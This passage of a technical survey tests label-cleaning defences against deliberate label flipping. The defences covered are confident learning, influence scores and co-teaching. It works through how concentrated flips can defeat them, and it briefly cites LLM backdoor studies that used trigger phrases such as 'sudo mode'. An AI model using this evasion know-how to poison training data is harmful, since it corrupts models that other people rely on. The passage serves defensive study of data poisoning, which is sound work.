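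Suppose half of all emails are spam, 20 percent of spam is labeled legitimate, and 10 percent of legitimate mail is labeled spam. An ideal model assigns a spam probability of 0.8 to every spam email and 0.1 to every legitimate email. Eight ninths of the emails labeled spam are spam, so the spam threshold is 0.8 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 1/9 ≈ 0.72. All the spam emails exceed this threshold, whatever their labels, and no legitimate emails do. The legitimate threshold is about 0.77. The probability of being legitimate is 0.9 for legitimate emails and 0.2 for spam, so only the legitimate emails exceed it.

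In the general proof, each threshold tⱼ is an average of the rates p(j|i) over the true classes i. Since p(j|j) is the largest of those rates, an example of true class j always reaches tⱼ. If it also reaches another threshold, the tie-breaking rule puts it in the correct column.

The ideal condition excludes hard examples, since every email in a class must receive the same prediction. A second theorem allows each prediction its own error, provided the error never moves the prediction across its class's threshold. In Northcutt and colleagues' example, the ideal dog probability for a photograph of a dog is 0.9 and the dog threshold is 0.8, so the model must underestimate by less than 0.1. The theorem also rules out examples that reach two thresholds, and its proof relies on the dataset growing without limit. The theorem comes close to assuming that the model already puts every example on the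 correct side of the threshold, so it is more useful as a description of what the method needs from a model than as evidence that a real model provides it.

An attacker has no reason to keep the noise class-conditional and can, for example, choose which spam emails to mislabel. If the model learns from those flipped labels, its held-out predictions also become unreliable. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) makes a similar objection to an earlier defense for support vector machines, which assumed that all labels flip independently with equal probability.

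### Results on CIFAR-10

Northcutt and colleagues changed 20, 40 or 70 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, using a table of class-to-class error rates. They also varied the table's sparsity, the share of class pairs that are never confused, and measured accuracy on the unaltered test set.

| Wrong labels | No cleaning | Best earlier method for finding clean data (INCV) | Simple disagreement | Confident joint |
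|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.2–79.2% | 87.8–89.6% | 89.4–90.2% | 90.9–91.3% |
| 40% | 57.3–60.8% | 73.6–85.4% | 83.2–84.2% | 86.6–86.9% |
| 70% | 26.8–29.7% | 25.3–34.8% | 30.6–39.3% | 32.4–41.8% |

The ranges cover four levels of sparsity. Most of the gain at 20 and 40 percent comes from using held-out predictions at all, since simple disagreement recovers most of the lost accuracy. The thresholds add about one to three more points.

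The default rule also removed many correct labels. With 20 percent noise and zero sparsity, its precision was 67 percent and its recall 86 percent. For a training set of 50,000 images, that means removing about 8,600 wrong labels and 4,200 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong labels from 20 to about 3.8 percent.

A test on Amazon product reviews gives weaker evidence. Cleaning raised a simple text classifier's accuracy from about 84 to 90 percent after 50 passes over a million reviews. But Northcutt and colleagues built the training set from all the reviews that confident learning had flagged plus a random sample of the others, so the method removed examples it had selected itself. They also note that the method handled sarcastic reviews poorly because the underlying classifier did.

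### Errors in benchmark test sets

Confident learning became well known through an audit of ten public test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used it in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* to choose examples for people to check. Five crowdworkers looked at each example, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

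The audit estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. Precision varied widely between datasets:

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet validation set | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 82 | 88% |

At these precisions, automatic relabeling would have increased the number of errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. It would have been risky for ImageNet too, because the workers agreed on the model's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels. The others included images that showed both classes or neither. False alarms included a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a runway seen from an airplane cockpit.

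Experts also reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including some that confident learning had not flagged. They judged 41 percent of the flagged labels and 16 percent of the unflagged ones to be wrong, so the audit raised its estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. Confident learning was a good way to direct human reviewers to likely errors, but it flagged only about 11 percent of the images, and these rates imply that it found roughly a quarter of the errors.

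### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that the performance of even strong systems built on confident learning varies significantly between datasets and kinds of noise.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with both random errors and mistakes by human annotators, confident learning separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.998, and 92 to 97 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. Its estimate of the error rate ranged from 70 to 101 percent of the true figure. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and human mistakes, AUROC fell to 0.925, and the method estimated that 34.7 percent of labels were wrong when the true figure was 41.3 percent. In one test it overestimated the error rate, giving 22.9 percent when the true figure was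 19.7 percent, and 76 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong.

The results were much worse on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers checked all 40,000 test pages and found that 11.8 percent had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0 percent, depending on the model that supplied the predictions. With cleanlab's default settings, it found less than a quarter of the problem labels. Flagging every label that differed from the model's prediction found 23.5 to 38.4 percent of them, at a precision of 38.3 to 53.3 percent.

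None of these evaluations used flips chosen by an attacker. They show that a defender cannot take a low estimated error rate as evidence that the labels are clean.

### Flips concentrated in one region

An adaptive flipper can turn cross-validation against the defender by making a false label the usual one for some recognizable kind of example. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The attacker can find a group of examples that share features and flip many of them. This is plausible for anyone who can see the data, and Zhao and colleagues mention a published flipping strategy that uses clustering to choose its targets.
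2. Every model in the cross-validation sees about the same share of flips in that group. Random folds ensure this when the group is large enough. If the attacker flips 60 of 100 similar emails, each model in a four-fold split trains on about 75 of them, including about 45 flips. Using more folds does not help, because each model then sees even more of the group.
3. The model can tell the group from other examples and learns its labels. The usual training loss rewards predicted probabilities that match how often each label occurs among examples that the model can distinguish.
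4. The defender has no other evidence about which labels in the group are true.

If all four hold, the models from every fold learn the attacker's rule, because holding out an example does not remove the false pattern in its label from the rest of the training data. The held-out predictions then support the flipped labels and contradict the correct ones.

For example, take 10,000 emails, half of them spam. One hundred of the spam emails are fake invoices, and the attacker relabels some of these as legitimate. Suppose the held-out probability of the given label averages 0.9 in both classes for all other emails, and the model's probability of "legitimate" for a fake invoice equals the share of fake invoices that carry that label. Both thresholds then stay close to 0.90.

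| Fake invoices flipped | p̂(legitimate) for fake invoices | Flagged by simple disagreement | Flagged by the confident joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | The 5 flips | The 5 flips |
| 20 | 0.20 | The 20 flips | None |
| 60 | 0.60 | The 40 correct labels | None |
| 95 | 0.95 | The 5 correct labels | The 5 correct labels |

Simple disagreement fails once more than half of a group's labels are flipped. If an attacker flips 60 of the 100 fake invoices, it removes the 40 that still have correct labels, so every remaining label in the group is false. Relabeling would make all 100 labels false. The attacker needs to flip only 0.6 percent of the dataset's labels. If the same 60 flips were scattered among all 5,000 spam emails, they would make up 1.2 percent of spam, and the model would probably contradict most of them.

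The confident joint fails sooner, but at first it only misses flipped labels. It flags a flipped invoice only if the model's predicted spam probability is at least about 0.90, and the probability falls below that once the attacker has flipped more than 10 of the 100. It starts to flag the correct labels only at about 90 flips. In between, it leaves the whole group out of its counts and estimates no errors there.

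Ranking rules can partly close this gap. With 20 flips, the flipped invoices have a predicted probability of 0.20 for their given label, so prune by class would remove them early if errors elsewhere led it to remove anything from the legitimate class. With 60 flips, that probability is 0.60 for the flipped invoices and 0.40 for the correctly labeled ones, so prune by class would rank the correctly labeled ones for removal first.

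### How completely must the model learn the false rule?

The premise about learning is the most doubtful, because a model may treat fake invoices largely as it treats other spam. Let r be the flipped share of the group, b the legitimate probability that the model would give these emails based on other spam, and λ the weight it puts on the group's own labels. A simple approximation is

p̂(legitimate) = λr + (1 − λ)b.

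With b = 0.05 and λ = 1, simple disagreement tips when 50 percent of the group's labels are flipped, as above, because the prediction then reaches one half. The required share rises to about 61 percent at λ = 0.8 and 95 percent at λ = 0.5. Below about λ = 0.47, the prediction stays below one half even if the entire group is flipped.

A defender can lower λ by cross-validating with a simpler model, or one with stronger precautions against overfitting. But such a model would also have trouble learning real exceptions, such as a small group of legitimate emails that resemble spam, so its predictions would contradict their correct labels.

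The test-set audit gives some evidence that stronger models repeat systematic label errors on data they did not train on. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the 1,428 validation images with a clear corrected label. NASNet-large, a high-capacity network, predicted the original wrong label for 19.6 percent of these images and the corrected label for 66.3 percent. The much smaller ResNet-18 predicted the wrong label for 6.5 percent and the corrected label for 82.4 percent.

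This only partly supports the premise. Even NASNet-large contradicted most of the wrong labels, although these errors were accidental, and nobody had concentrated them to mislead a model. Another possible explanation, given in the audit, is that researchers had tuned the larger models to score well on the same faulty validation labels. The low estimates on RVL-CDIP are consistent with a model that had learned patterned mistakes, but a weak model could also produce them.

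A defender can undermine the second premise by putting similar examples in the same fold. If all 100 fake invoices share a fold, the model that classifies them was trained on none of their labels and must rely on other spam, so its predictions would probably contradict the flipped labels. Models would also have to classify every real exception without training on any similar example. The defender also has to group the data correctly without knowing which labels the attacker flipped.

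A defender can also take predictions from a model trained on separate, trustworthy labels, which is evidence the defender lacks under the fourth premise. Northcutt and colleagues did this for WebVision, a set of over a million web images, using a network trained on ImageNet. They did it for speed, but it also meant that flipped labels in WebVision could not have taught the network a false rule. Few defenders have a suitable model with the same classes as their own data.

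No published experiment appears to test confident learning against flips chosen to defeat it. Dey and Islam (2026) come closest in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, where they test it on flips chosen to plant a backdoor. In one case, the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 67 percent after cleaning. The attacker who chose those flips did not account for confident learning, and the paper's defense-aware attacker targets other detectors. Flips concentrated in one group should defeat confident learning when the model learns that group well, but no one has measured how many flips an attacker would need against a real network.

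## Influence scores and labels that harm the trained model

Influence methods estimate how each example affects the trained model's performance, and treat a label as suspect when the model would do better without it. Neighbor votes and held-out predictions instead compare a label with the rest of the data. Influence scores are closer to what a defender wants to know, but they can misidentify false labels, because a correct label can make the model worse and a false one can have no effect.

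### Retraining without each example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train with and without it and compare the errors on examples with reliable labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) built a defense on this comparison, Reject on Negative Impact, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. For each new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the filter's initial pool. They trained the filter with and without the new email and counted the change in errors on the validation emails. They repeated this for five draws and rejected the email if the average increase in errors was too large.

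The defense was tested on dictionary attacks, in which a spammer sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter has learned these emails as spam, it treats the same words in legitimate mail as signs of spam. After learning from any one attack email, the filter correctly classified at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails on average. None of 120 ordinary spam emails caused a drop of more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every attack email without a false alarm.

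These attack emails really were spam, so the experiment did not involve label flips. An email containing most of a dictionary also affects far more words than an ordinary email with a flipped label, and it was one of only 21 training emails.

Reject on Negative Impact failed against a focused attack, in which the spammer fills emails with words expected in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid. With 100 such emails added to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target message 32 percent of the time. The defense could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam because they affected the classification of a message outside the validation set.

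Retraining is also slow. If a network takes an hour to train, retraining it with each of 50,000 examples left out in turn takes 50,000 hours, or almost six years on one machine. Nelson and colleagues kept the retraining time down by using tiny training sets, which work for a simple spam filter but not for a deep network.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) replaced retraining with a formula from robust statistics. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n training examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. The derivation has three steps.

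1. At θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so no small change in the parameters improves the fit. Removing z takes away its share of the loss and leaves a gradient of −(1/n)∇L(z, θ̂).
2. A small parameter change Δ alters the gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The new minimum is where the gradient returns to zero, so Δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
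3. The loss on a test example t changes by about its own gradient times Δ.

Together these give

change in loss on t when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A negative value means that removing z would reduce the test loss, which makes z suspect. Each part of the formula has its own role:

- **1/n** is the weight of one example in the average loss.
- **∇L(z, θ̂)** describes how z pulls on the parameters. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly.
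- **H⁻¹** converts that pull into movement. The parameters move furthest in directions that the other training examples barely constrain.
- **∇L(t, θ̂)** describes how the loss on t responds to the movement.

The derivation assumes that the average loss is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with weight decay meets these conditions, but deep networks generally do not.

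With p parameters, computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and one gradient by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H without forming the full matrix. For logistic regression on MNIST, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86, even though the network had not fully converged.

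### Scores with and without a trusted set

A defender with a trusted set can average the formula over the trusted examples. The defender then needs to multiply H⁻¹ by only one vector, the average trusted gradient, and take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. The sign of the score separates training examples that help the model from those that harm it.

Self-influence needs no trusted set, because it puts the training example itself in place of t:

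self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The self-influence of a training example z is how much the loss on z would rise if z were left out of training. It is never negative when H, the Hessian of the training loss, is positive definite, so it does not distinguish helpful labels from harmful ones. A high value means that the model fits the label largely because it trained on that example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as a model bending to accommodate an example that other data do not support.

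For logistic regression, self-influence equals (1/n)(1 − q)² · xᵀH⁻¹x, where q is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. The factor (1 − q)² measures how badly the model fits the label, and xᵀH⁻¹x measures how unusual the features are. Correctly labeled examples with unusual features can therefore score highly too.

Koh and Liang used self-influence to find mislabeled emails in Enron1, a spam dataset. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels on 4,147 training emails and trained logistic regression on word counts. They simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels among them. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, the reviewer found flips faster this way than by checking emails at random or by highest training loss, and needed fewer checks to restore accuracy on 1,035 test emails. They report the results as curves,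 without detection percentages.

The comparison with training loss is more informative because it suggests that the extra factor in self-influence helps. But the flips were random, and the simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so false alarms only wasted time.

Another experiment by Koh and Liang shows how a correct label can do harm. They trained a model to predict hospital readmission using data from about 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three were readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 children who were not readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three readmitted children pushed the model toward the error, yet nobody had changed their labels. A defender who deleted them as suspect would lose all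 the training evidence about readmitted children.

### TracIn, Data Shapley and relabeling

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by using copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, it takes the dot product of the loss gradients for a training example and a test example, then multiplies the result by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The sum over all copies estimates how much training on the first example reduced the loss on the second. Using the same example for both gives a version of self-influence. Because TracIn uses the model's states during training, it does not assume convergence, but it does not estimate what a model retrained without the example would do.

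Data Shapley, proposed by Ghorbani and Zou in 2019, measures an example's effect in training sets of every size. An example's value is the average change in performance when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the training examples one at a time and retraining after each addition. Negative values indicate harmful examples. Exact calculation is feasible only for tiny datasets or special models, so defenders have to sample orders or use approximations. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) mentions influence functions as one such approximation.

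Influence can also guide relabeling. Kong, Shen and Huang use it for this purpose in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (2022). The basic calculation follows from Koh and Liang's formula for replacing one training example with another. If the defender changes the label of x from y to y′, the loss on t changes by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L((x, y), θ̂) − ∇L((x, y′), θ̂)].

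A defender can calculate this for each possible y′ and choose the label that reduces the trusted loss most, which may not be the true label. In the hospital example, this rule could change the records of the three readmitted children to "not readmitted". These false labels would improve the model's predictions for other children.

### Ten flips in one place

Scoring examples one at a time can fail when several flips jointly cause the same error. Suppose 14 training examples have identical features and belong to the same true class. An attacker flips ten of them, leaving four with correct labels. A model that predicts the more common label misclassifies examples with these features. If the defender removes any one flip, the nine remaining false labels still outnumber the four correct ones, so the error does not change and each flip scores zero. Removing six flips produces a tie, and the prediction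 becomes correct only when the defender removes a seventh.

Influence functions use the loss instead of the error, and the loss changes gradually. A logistic model with a separate parameter for this location and no weight decay gives the false class a probability of 10/14, or about 0.71. If the trusted set contains one example with these features and the correct label, the scores for single examples are as follows.

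| Score | Each flipped label | Each correct label | Labels that look worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trusted error after removal | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Influence on trusted loss | −0.071 | +0.179 | Flipped |
| Self-influence | 0.029 | 0.179 | Correct |
| Data Shapley, based on trusted accuracy | −0.097 | +0.117 | Flipped |

(The Data Shapley values give the model half credit for a tie or for no data at this location.)

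Influence on the trusted loss gives every flip a negative score and every correct label a positive one. Data Shapley does the same, even though it uses accuracy instead of loss, because many random orders include a point where the votes are close and one more label can change the result. Reject on Negative Impact may benefit similarly because its small training sets would rarely contain many members of the same clump.

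Self-influence gives the correct labels more than six times the score of the flipped ones because the model has learned the false rule and now fits the correct labels badly. TracIn's self-influence has the same weakness once the model has learned the majority label. An attacker who can outnumber the correct labels in one region therefore defeats both self-influence and confident learning, because the remaining data support the false labels.

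Relabeling one flipped point in the example would reduce the trusted loss by about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for removing it, because the corrected point then adds a vote for the true class. This advantage depends on the trusted example, because without it the defender would not know which labels to change.

### From single scores to groups

A group's influence on the trusted loss is the sum of its members' influences. For the ten flips, the predicted reduction in trusted loss after removal is 0.71, but the actual reduction is 1.25. Summing also overestimates how many flips must be removed to change the model's prediction, giving ten when seven are enough.

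Koh and colleagues found similar underestimates in real data. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training examples from each, with each group containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training set. Some groups shared feature values, some formed clusters, and others contained examples that strongly influenced the same test point. Summed influence usually understated the effect of removing a group, but it ranked the groups well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effect. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

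They also proved a result that covers the example above. When k identical examples leave the training set of a two-class linear model, influence understates the change in the model's raw output by a factor of about

1 / (1 − k · c),

where c measures how much of the model's resistance to change in that direction comes from a single copy. In the example, c is 1/14, so the factor for seven flips is 2. The true change is about 1.7 times the influence estimate, because the result uses a second approximation of its own. The factor grows when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. An isolated clump of flips is therefore just the kind of group whose effect the scores understate most.

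Koh and colleagues caution that the good ranking may not hold in general, and they construct artificial groups for which influence has the wrong sign. A defender also has to know which examples to group, because there are far too many possible subsets to score them all. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for interactions between examples and uses optimization to search for the most influential group. The correction made the estimates for linear models more accurate.

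Groups are easier to find when the defender knows who supplied each label. Koh and colleagues scored each crowdworker's contributions as a group in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and the scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing that worker's data. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, they scored automatic labeling rules, each of which assigns one label to many examples. Rules that labeled more examples had more influence, but rules with more accurate labels did not, so a defender could learn little from a high score about whether a rule's labels were right.

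### Does the approximation hold in deep networks?

The formula's assumptions fail in deep networks because these have many minima and training often stops before reaching one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in networks of increasing size. Even in a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

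For larger networks, they selected the 40 most influential training examples for a test image, removed each in turn and continued training. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
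| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were noisy. Two more passes of training over the full dataset, with nothing removed, reduced the loss on one of those images by 0.68. The effect of one image among 1.2 million is hard to detect against changes of that size.

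Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may cause much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and, contrary to Basu and colleagues, found no significant effect of network width or depth. In a larger network, the test loss jumped when they continued training after removing an example, which indicates that the network had left its original minimum. The "true" effect of the removal then includes a change that has little to do with the missing example. Their own estimates still became much less accurate in larger networks on MNIST, so their paper weakens the evidence against influence functions but doesn't show that they work in such networks.

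Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a more constructive reply. They divide the gap between influence and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two procedures answer different questions:

- Retraining may start from fresh parameters, while influence starts from the trained ones.
- Influence calculations usually include a damping term, which keeps the parameters close to where they were.
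- Retraining gives an unfinished network more time to learn all its examples.

The other two parts are errors in the approximation itself, from treating the network's response as linear and from estimating the product with H⁻¹. Bae and colleagues found these much smaller, so they compared influence with a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. It adjusts the trained network to fit one example less well while penalizing changes to its parameters and its predictions on the training data.

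On MNIST, influence estimates for a two-layer network had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 with the results of retraining from scratch and 0.99 with the new target. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that this quantity is still useful for finding mislabeled examples.

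This supports using influence to rank examples for a defender to review. It gives much less support to automatic filtering, because a defender who deletes examples usually trains a new model from scratch, and influence failed to predict the result of that retraining. Removing examples in groups adds a further problem, since Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples at once.

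### Tests on mislabeled and poisoned data

Recent studies often evaluate influence methods by whether they find bad examples, which avoids the dispute about retraining. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flips 20 percent of the labels at random in five two-class language datasets. It fine-tunes models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and uses AUROC to compare how well influence methods detect the flipped labels. This test favors the methods because random flips seldom form a local majority like the one in the 14-example calculation.

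Training randomness can also give the same example different scores in two runs on the same data. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this variation by treating influence estimation as a statistical test. Its experiments cover mislabeled images and the language model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on instructions that include biased material about Joe Biden and abortion.

Evidence on deliberate poisoning is less encouraging. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a test example affected by the attack back to the training data. In its experiments on deep networks, leading influence methods applied directly failed to identify the poisoned examples accurately. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) planted backdoors by adding phrases such as "sudo mode" to harmful instructions. Influence methods found the poisoned examples well with one trigger phrase, but their accuracy fell significantly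 as the number of triggers increased. RepSim, a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of examples, performed better. These attacks alter inputs as well as desired outputs, so they are not label flips, but the experiments test the same kind of score.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to protect models that summarize text. The attack pairs positive documents with negative summaries, which resembles a label flip. The defense averages each training pair's influence over 1,000 clean validation documents, then tries to make the model unlearn the suspicious pairs. With a faster approximation called DataInf, scoring takes less than an hour on one GPU for a model with 400 million parameters, so computing time is no longer a strong objection for models of that size.

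To plant a lasting bias, poisoned examples must have a disproportionately large effect as a group. The paper claims this of each example, but the effect can be spread over many of them. In the 14-example calculation, each correct label has a larger effect on the trusted loss than each flipped label, although the flipped labels control the prediction. A defender who uses clean validation data should therefore look at the sign of the score as well as its size.

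### What the trusted set reveals to an attacker

The trusted set determines which harm an influence score can detect. In the 14-example calculation, the flips receive negative scores only because one trusted example shares their location. Without it, the model's parameter for that location would not affect the trusted loss, and all 14 examples would score zero. Real models share parameters between regions, so their scores would usually be small rather than zero.

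Suppose fake invoices make up 1 percent of all email and the defender has a trusted set of 100 verified emails drawn at random. The chance that the set contains no fake invoices is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An attacker who flips the labels on fake invoices without seeing the trusted set therefore faces about a 63 percent chance that it contains at least one. If 20 kinds of email each make up 1 percent of the total, about seven will be missing from the trusted set on average. An attacker who can see the set can choose one of the missing kinds to mislabel.

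Knowing the trusted set also helps an attacker when the set has no complete gaps. Because the defender averages the score over all trusted examples, a flip can worsen the model's prediction on one example and still look harmless if it slightly improves predictions on others. An attacker who also has the training data can train a similar model, calculate the scores in advance and keep only flips with scores near zero or above. The attacker can also use the same formula to find the flips that are most damaging for a chosen target.

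The focused attack on Reject on Negative Impact shows that harm to emails unlike those in the validation set can escape detection, even when the attacker has not seen that set. None of the experiments above tests an attacker who has seen it. Keeping the set secret prevents the attacker from deliberately targeting the kinds of email it lacks, but only more verified examples can fill those gaps. Increasing a random sample from 100 emails to 500 reduces the chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of the data from 37 percent to 0.7 percent. The larger sample would still miss a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data about 61 percent of the time.

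## Co-teaching and other methods that keep the low-loss examples

Sample selection treats a label as suspect when the network is slow to fit it. At each stage of training, the algorithm learns from the examples with the lowest loss and skips the rest. It measures the loss on the training examples themselves, before the network has memorized the wrong labels. Confident learning instead holds examples out so that a network cannot simply repeat their labels, which takes extra training runs.

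### Why low loss suggests a correct label

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A label with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.05 has a loss of 3.0.

Deep networks tend to fit simple patterns shared by many examples before they fit exceptions. Correct labels mostly follow such patterns, so the network learns them before random wrong labels, which it has to memorize one at a time. The small-loss premise is therefore that a low loss early in training indicates that a label is probably correct.

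*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) reports this order on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of labels wrong. In the first epochs (passes over the training data), the network was more accurate on correctly labeled examples than on mislabeled ones. This held both when the errors were random and when all mislabeled examples in a class had the same false label. The paper does not explain why losses behave this way in neural networks, or when they would not.

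*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a partial answer for a simplified model of training. It proves that at the end of an early stage, every correctly labeled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabeled one has a loss of at least log 2. With two classes, log 2 is the loss when the model assigns the given label a probability of 0.5. At that point, the model therefore predicts the true class of every training example, even the mislabeled ones, and a real network that could do this would have little need for cleaner data.

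The useful period for selection is also limited. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that most selection methods, including its own, depend on this early learning. The network still fits many correct labels badly if selection starts too soon, and has begun to fit the wrong ones if it starts too late.

### Co-teaching step by step

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks at once. The networks have the same architecture but different random starting parameters. Training proceeds in batches of 128 examples, and the defender must supply τ, an estimate of the share of wrong labels. For each batch:

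1. Both networks compute the loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, keeping a share R(T) of the batch in epoch T.
3. The networks exchange selections. Each one updates its parameters using only the examples that the other selected.

The share kept falls over the first ten epochs and then stays constant:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1).

With τ = 0.2, each network keeps 98 percent of the batch in the first epoch, 90 percent in the fifth and 80 percent from the tenth onward. The algorithm can keep almost everything at first because the networks have not yet had time to memorize wrong labels.

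The exchange is meant to stop errors from building up. If a single network trains on a mislabeled example it selected, its loss on that example falls, and it becomes more likely to select the example again. A second network with different starting parameters may have made different mistakes and may reject the example.

Accuracy depends heavily on the estimate τ. If τ is below the true share of wrong labels, ε, even a perfect ranking leaves (ε − τ)/(1 − τ) of the kept labels wrong. Han and colleagues varied τ on MNIST with half of the labels changed at random. Accuracy was 75.9 percent when τ was half the true rate, 91.3 percent at the true rate, 98.6 percent at 1.25 times the true rate and 79.4 percent at 1.5 times. Dropping somewhat more than the noise rate probably helps because the ranking is imperfect, so the extra drops remove wrong labels that it missed. Losing the extra examples does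 little harm on MNIST, where many of the digits are easy and similar to one another.

In their main experiments, Han and colleagues assume that the defender knows the true noise rate, and they suggest estimating it from validation data when it is unknown. In a label-flipping attack, this rate is the attacker's flip budget, which the attacker has no reason to reveal.

### One batch, random flips and low-loss flips

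Consider an invented batch of 128 images in ten classes, with 26 wrong labels, or about 20 percent. After the tenth epoch, each network keeps the 102 examples with the lowest losses. If the flips are random, the losses might look like this:

| Examples | Number | Typical loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 92 | 0.1 | 92 |
| Ambiguous image, flipped label | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Hard, correct label | 10 | 1.6 | 6 |
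| Clear image, flipped label | 22 | 3.0 | 0 |

The network drops 22 of the 26 examples with flipped labels and only four correctly labeled ones, all of them hard examples. The share of wrong labels among the examples it learns from falls from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

Now suppose the attacker chooses 26 flips that the network fits early, with a typical loss of 0.05, while the 92 easy and 10 hard examples keep their losses. The network keeps all 26 flips and 76 easy examples. It drops 16 easy examples and all 10 hard ones, all of which have correct labels. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 20.3 percent to 25.5 percent.

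Exchanging selections does not help if the flips follow a pattern that both networks learn early, because both train on the same labels and each passes the flipped examples to the other. Overestimating the noise rate as a precaution makes the result slightly worse. If the defender drops 25 percent of the 128-example batch, 26 of the remaining 96 labels (27 percent) are wrong.

More generally, suppose the defender knows the flip rate ε exactly and drops that share of the data. The share of wrong labels among the examples that remain depends on how the flips rank by loss:

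| Labels flipped | Flips have the highest losses | Flips and correct labels have similar losses | Flips have the lowest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 45% | 0% | 45% | 82% |

When losses are similar, selection does no better than discarding examples at random. The last column equals ε/(1 − ε), so backfiring adds a lot to the harm at high flip rates but very little at 1 percent. At a low flip rate, the attacker gains mainly because the flips stay in the training data.

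### The original experiments

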